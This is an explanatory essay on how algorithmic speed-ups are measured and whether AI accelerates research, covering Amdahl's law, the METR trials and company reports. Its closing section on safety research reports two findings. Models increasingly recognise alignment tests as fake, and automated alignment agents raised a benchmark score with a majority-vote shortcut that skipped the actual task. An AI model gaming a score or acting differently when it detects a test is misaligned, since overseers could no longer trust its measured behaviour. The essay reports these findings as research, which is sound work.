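With few constraints, a search soon finds one of the many solutions. With many, it seldom has to set more than a few variables before it meets a contradiction, so it can rule out large groups of assignments at once. The hardest puzzles lie in between, near a critical ratio of about 4.27 constraints per variable, where large random puzzles change from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. There, a search may set dozens of variables before it discovers that an early choice was wrong. (The average of 220,000 is misleading at this ratio. Many of the puzzles have no solution, and a few with enormous numbers of them pull the average up.)

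A developer who tests a solver only on puzzles with two constraints per variable could truthfully report that it handles a million variables, even though it might fail on puzzles with a few hundred variables near the critical constraint-to-variable ratio. Running both it and the rival solver on the same puzzles at several ratios would reveal this.

### Growth with problem size

Researchers often test a new method on small problems because large ones take too long, but a method that is faster on small problems can be slower on large ones. Suppose an old method takes 2^(0.3n) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 0.001 × 2^(0.5n). The new method takes fewer steps only when n is below 50, because its step count grows faster.

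| Problem size (n) | Old method, steps | New method, steps | New method is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 512 | 33 | 16 times faster |
| 50 | 32,768 | 33,554 | about equal |
| 70 | 2.1 million | 34 million | 16 times slower |
| 100 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1,000 times slower |

If each step takes a microsecond, both methods finish in under a millisecond at n = 30, and a paper that tested no larger n could truthfully report a 16-fold speed-up. At n = 100, the old method takes 18 minutes and the new one takes 13 days.

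A speed-up measured at a single size doesn't show how each method's running time grows with n, but timings at several sizes can. The growth rate is the number of times the running time doubles, divided by the increase in n. Between n = 30 and n = 70, the new method's time doubles 20 times, a rate of 20/40, or 0.5, while the old method's doubles 12 times, a rate of 0.3. The two running times are equal when 2^(0.2n) = 1,000, at n = 49.8, and the new method is slower above that size.

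Physicists had to deal with the same difficulty when companies began selling early quantum computers. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, define speed-up as a ratio that depends on the problem size N:

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N)

C(N) is the time an ordinary computer needs and Q(N) the time the quantum device needs. What matters is whether S(N) rises as the problems get larger, since a constant ratio may only mean that one machine has faster parts. The claim also depends on which ordinary algorithm supplies C(N), so they give each comparison its own name:

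- A provable speed-up requires a proof that no ordinary algorithm can keep up.
- A strong speed-up is relative to the best ordinary algorithm that could exist, whether or not anyone has found it.
- A speed-up with no further label is relative to the best algorithm available.
- A potential speed-up is relative to one particular algorithm or a chosen set of them.
- A limited speed-up is relative to an ordinary algorithm that works in much the same way as the quantum device.

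These names would have helped in the dispute over independent sets. The neural network had a potential speed-up over the one slow algorithm in the original paper, but its developers described it as a speed-up over existing solvers in general.

Rønnow and colleagues applied the definitions to the D-Wave Two, a quantum device with about 500 working quantum bits. They found no evidence of a speed-up over simulations on ordinary computers across the whole set of random test problems, and comparisons on selected groups of problems were inconclusive. They also warn that a device can falsely appear to have an advantage if it spends at least a fixed time on every problem. It keeps running after it has solved the small problems, so its running time hardly rises with size among them. Extending that trend to large problems underestimates the time they need. To avoid this, a tester has to find the best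 running time for each problem size separately.

### Fewer operations on paper

A mathematical proof can establish how an algorithm's operation count grows for all input sizes, which timings cannot do. In October and November 2026, OpenAI published several such proofs, some about widely used algorithms. One of these algorithms is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs in mobile phones and MRI scanners. It takes about n log n operations for n samples, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, or about 20 for a million samples.

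OpenAI's first result, on 6 October, lowered the operation count to n(log n)^(1−ε), with ε = 10^−13. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls this amazing but "of absolutely no practical value, for now". For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20, so the count falls by a factor of 20^ε, or about 1 + 3 × 10^−13. This saves about six millionths of one operation out of 20 million. Halving the count would require an n with 2^(10^13) binary digits. Both figures assume that the new algorithm has no overhead.

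A faster Fourier transform also speeds up the multiplication of large numbers. To multiply 1234 by 5678, a computer can transform the digits of both numbers, multiply the results position by position and transform back. This gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, the sums that appear in long multiplication before carrying. Carrying then gives 7,006,652. This method is extra work for small numbers, but for numbers with millions of digits it is far quicker than multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

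vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) explains how OpenAI's multiplication algorithm speeds up the transform. It arranges the values in a grid with one dimension for each of several different prime numbers and carries out steps along many dimensions at once. These combined steps are a simpler kind of transform, and the algorithm can do a large batch of them slightly faster than one at a time. The gain appears only when there are many dimensions, and this makes the problem enormous. A grid with 25 dimensions has at least as many entries as the product of the first 25 primes, about 2 × 10^36, which no computer could store.

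For multiplication, the original value of ε was 2^−182. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) argues that people who mock this number miss the point. Harvey helped find the previous record algorithm, which takes n log n steps. All the progress from 1971 until that algorithm removed a factor of log log n, and (log n)^ε eventually outgrows that factor however small ε is. He is right that the result matters in theory, since most experts had believed n log n to be the limit. But with the original ε, (log n)^ε overtakes log log n only when n is around 2^(2^(2^190)).

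By 12 October, people and AI agents had increased the savings, raising ε to about 0.001 for the Fourier transform and 0.0016 for multiplication, according to the website Big O Speedrun. For a Fourier transform of a million samples, this would save 0.3% of the operations. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs only about n√(log n) operations, and that no method in the same model can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that this could reduce the number of operations by a factor of four to five at a million samples.

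That would be a valuable gain if every operation took the same time, but the proof counts only operations that add two existing values after multiplying each by any constant. It doesn't count fetching values from memory, which takes up most of the running time of real Fourier software. Large constants can also magnify rounding errors. Maier mentions a 1973 proof that n log n operations are necessary if no constant is larger than 1, so any algorithm that does substantially better must use larger ones.

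OpenAI has released neither a program nor a figure for the constant factor in front of n√(log n). If that factor were ten times the ordinary method's, the new method would need fewer operations only when √(log n) was above 10, or with more than 2^100 samples. One outsider rebuilt the Lean proof within a day and it passed, but the proof covers the number of operations, not the running time.

For problems that take exponential time, even a lower exponent can be of little use. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an algorithm for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The algorithm takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, while the classic method takes about 2^(0.5n). With 100 numbers, the classic method takes about 10^15 steps and the new one about half as many, before any overhead.

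OpenAI's October algorithm for logic puzzles is an extreme case. It overturned a widely held belief about how quickly such puzzles must get harder as they grow. Recht, relying on ChatGPT, reports that the algorithm tries every assignment when a puzzle has fewer than 10^(10^25) variables. The universe has around 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down a puzzle large enough to benefit from the faster method. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms.

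Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects no direct practical use for the October results either, but thinks that people who keep raising this don't understand how mathematics progresses. He argues that once mathematicians understand the new ideas, they will find other uses for them, some practical. The Fourier results give his argument some support, because the saving in the exponent grew from 10^−13 to 1/2 in seven weeks. Finding out whether any of these results save time would require writing the program and running it against the best existing Fourier software on the same machine.

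## Whether automation speeds up research as a whole

Even a faster method may do little to speed up research as a whole, because it usually shortens only one step. A project also needs data, equipment, checking and a write-up, and the steps that stay slow limit how quickly it can finish.

### The formula for the overall gain

Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that adding processors helps only with the work they can share. Let p be the share of the original time that the faster part used to take, and s the number of times faster it becomes:

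overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent on checking. If automation makes everything except the checking ten times faster, the other 80 days shrink to eight. The project then takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, the 20 days of checking would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

| Change | Checking (days) | Everything else (days) | Overall gain |
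|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Everything else 10 times faster | 20 | 8 | 3.6 |
| Everything else 100 times faster | 20 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Everything else 10 times faster, checking twice as fast | 10 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Everything else 10 times faster, checking twice as slow | 40 | 8 | 2.1 |

After the tenfold speed-up, checking takes up 71% of the project, so halving it saves more time than any further speed-up elsewhere. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, argues that science is already moving towards this bottleneck, because AI can propose far more hypotheses than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can handle. Automated reviewers could shorten the checking, but only if people can rely on their verdicts. A guided search that reduces the number of laboratory experiments also shortens only one step of the project.

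The formula assumes that the project stays the same and that its steps happen one after another. In a laboratory with many projects, one team may generate ideas while another tests them. Once the testers are working full time, the laboratory benefits from better ideas but not from additional ones. If the share of ideas that pass their test rises from one in ten to one in two, each success takes an average of two tests instead of ten.

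### Asking researchers: Kosmos

The simplest way to estimate the gain is to ask researchers how long the work would have taken them. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) does this for a system of the same name, built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, it runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches and adds summaries of the results to a shared store, which it uses to plan the next cycle. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites code or a paper.

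Seven academic groups that worked with the company reviewed the findings after five, ten and 20 cycles and estimated how long they would have needed to reach them. The average estimate for 20 cycles was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. Even if these groups are typical of possible users, with only seven estimates the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 3.8 to 8.4 months.

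Mitchener and colleagues also made a separate estimate from the amount of work in a run. They assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis, and works 174 hours a month. An average run includes 1,500 papers and 166 analyses:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 4.1 months

More than half of that time goes on reading, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full for one project. With 150 papers, the same calculation gives 2.1 months.

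Neither estimate measures time saved, because nobody did the same work without Kosmos. People who have already seen a finding may also misjudge how long it would have taken to reach. Several scientists who evaluated the system's output are co-authors of the paper, so they had some stake in the result.

The time saved also depends on how much of the output is right. Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three of the reports, without seeing the code or papers behind them, and found 79.4% accurate. The published percentages fit these counts:

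| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Statements interpreting the results were the least reliable. A user can expect about one statement in five to be wrong but doesn't know which, so somebody has to check them all. Kosmos also needs data that people have already collected. If collecting the data takes a year and analysing them would take six months, replacing the analysis with a one-day run and a month of checking cuts the project from 18 months to about 13, which makes it about 1.4 times faster.

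### Randomised trials

A trial can measure how long people take instead of asking them to estimate it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes one that the evaluation organisation METR ran in 2025. In it, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

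Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown figure is out of date. But the developers' mistake about their own work is still a good reason to be careful with estimates like those for Kosmos.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models speed developers up, but warned that this kind of trial was no longer reliable. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. A trial without those tasks will tend to underestimate the benefit. In July, METR (2026) wrote that an accurate experiment on researchers was very difficult to run. It cited self-reported gains of about fourfold in the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview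 and about twofold in its own research, and noted that both reports advise great caution.

METR tried a different design in November. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used an AI model to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a language model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

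Everyone does the same task, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. But the result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The measured time also left out the time people spent waiting for the machines. And the task gives quicker feedback than most research questions, because a program's running time is easy to measure, so a model can try many changes and keep those that help.

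### Counting what research produces

Researchers can also compare output before and after AI tools arrive. One public source for this comparison is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight GPUs in the shortest time. METR (2026) found in April that AI agents were credited with four recent records. That is a modest number, and some of the agents' ideas may have come from published work in their training data. But the contest is a useful measure because a record counts only if the training is faster.

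Counts of code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Amdahl's law can give a lower figure. If coding took 40% of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the overall speedup would be 1/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5. But this formula leaves out the value of the extra work researchers do when a task becomes faster, such as running analyses they would once have skipped. On the other hand, eight times as much code may have much less than eight times the value, since people write the most important code first.

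In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to measure output far better than any of these studies. The paper described an unnamed American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, with each team receiving it at a randomly chosen time. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

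The design used randomization, as a trial does, to separate the tool's effect from other changes, while also following real research at a company from discovery to products, as an output measure can. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts with them about the tool and the laboratory, and they took the matter to the university.

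In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that its author was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy law, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was wrong.

The reported 44% rise in discoveries was plausible, since it is much smaller than the gains claimed for many AI tools and would fit a tool that speeds up one step of several. But even a flawless regression on data of unknown origin gives no information about any laboratory, and rerunning the paper's code would only have returned the same numbers. Readers needed the company to confirm that the experiment had taken place, which was difficult because the company was anonymous. The paper's failure therefore gives no evidence either way on whether AI helps materials scientists.

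### Anthropic's pace of development

AI companies have unusually detailed records of their own progress, and their employees use the newest models first. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small outside team spent 11 weeks reviewing some of Anthropic's data on models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

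The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The estimate measures how fast test scores rise, which reflects the speed of research as a whole better than the time taken for one task does. But it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

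The imprecision has practical consequences. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the company's report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

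The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's capability scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and its 80% applies to the period since then. The redactions make it hard for anyone else to determine the cause.

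### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI has automated some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing and investment.

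The next month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Both accounts can be true, because the October finding concerns the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu described AI's contribution to it. If AI made researchers 30% more productive while each further advance took 30% more work, progress would continue at its old rate and a capability index would show no acceleration. AI would still be a major factor in the gains, because progress would have slowed without it.

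The October report is better evidence on speed because it is based on a measured trend. Both accounts may be biased, though, because a safety report is easier to defend if the company finds no runaway acceleration, and a company launching products has reason to present its progress as fast.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

In November, OpenAI published a narrower measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

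Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the annual fall in perplexity went from 2% to 14%.

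This change doesn't mean that research at OpenAI became seven times faster. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

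The acceleration could also come from earlier research being applied late. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. On this account, the same delay explains both the slow period and the fast one. If the fall since late 2022 had been spread evenly, it would have been about 0.05 a year, and the recent rate would be roughly three times the average instead of seven.

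Other measures show no such jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which could explain why perplexity broke its trend while two capability indices did not. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that it does not capture reinforcement learning, which later teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence of how much of that improvement AI caused.

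### Safety research done by AI

AI companies hope that AI will also speed up research on keeping AI systems safe. This research is hard to automate because many of its questions have answers that can't be checked easily. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model would behave well if it had real power and believed nobody was watching. Giving the model such power in an experiment could be dangerous, and a test may not reveal the answer if the model recognises it as a test. In a November 2026 study listed among METR's notes, investigator agents explored 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake.

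Some safety questions do have a score, and there automation has worked well. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

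share recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents recovered 97% in about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of around $18,000. In the example, these results correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems and 47% on new coding problems. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement.

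Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and had the strong model choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. The researchers could catch this because they knew what the experiment was for and could inspect the method. The agents could test hundreds of ideas because the researchers already had the correct answers. In the real problem the experiment stands in for, people would supervise an AI system on questions whose answers they don't know.

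Models have done less well on research work that can't be scored automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on tasks relevant to AI research, including some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a central part of safety research, and in this test experts had to read each design to judge its quality.

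By Amdahl's law, if expert judgement takes half the time in a safety project and AI can't shorten it, the project can become at most twice as fast. If judgement takes only a tenth of the time in capabilities research, where benchmarks provide scores, that work could become up to ten times faster. These shares are invented, but if judgement does take a larger share of the time in safety research, the same AI tools will speed up capabilities research more than safety research.
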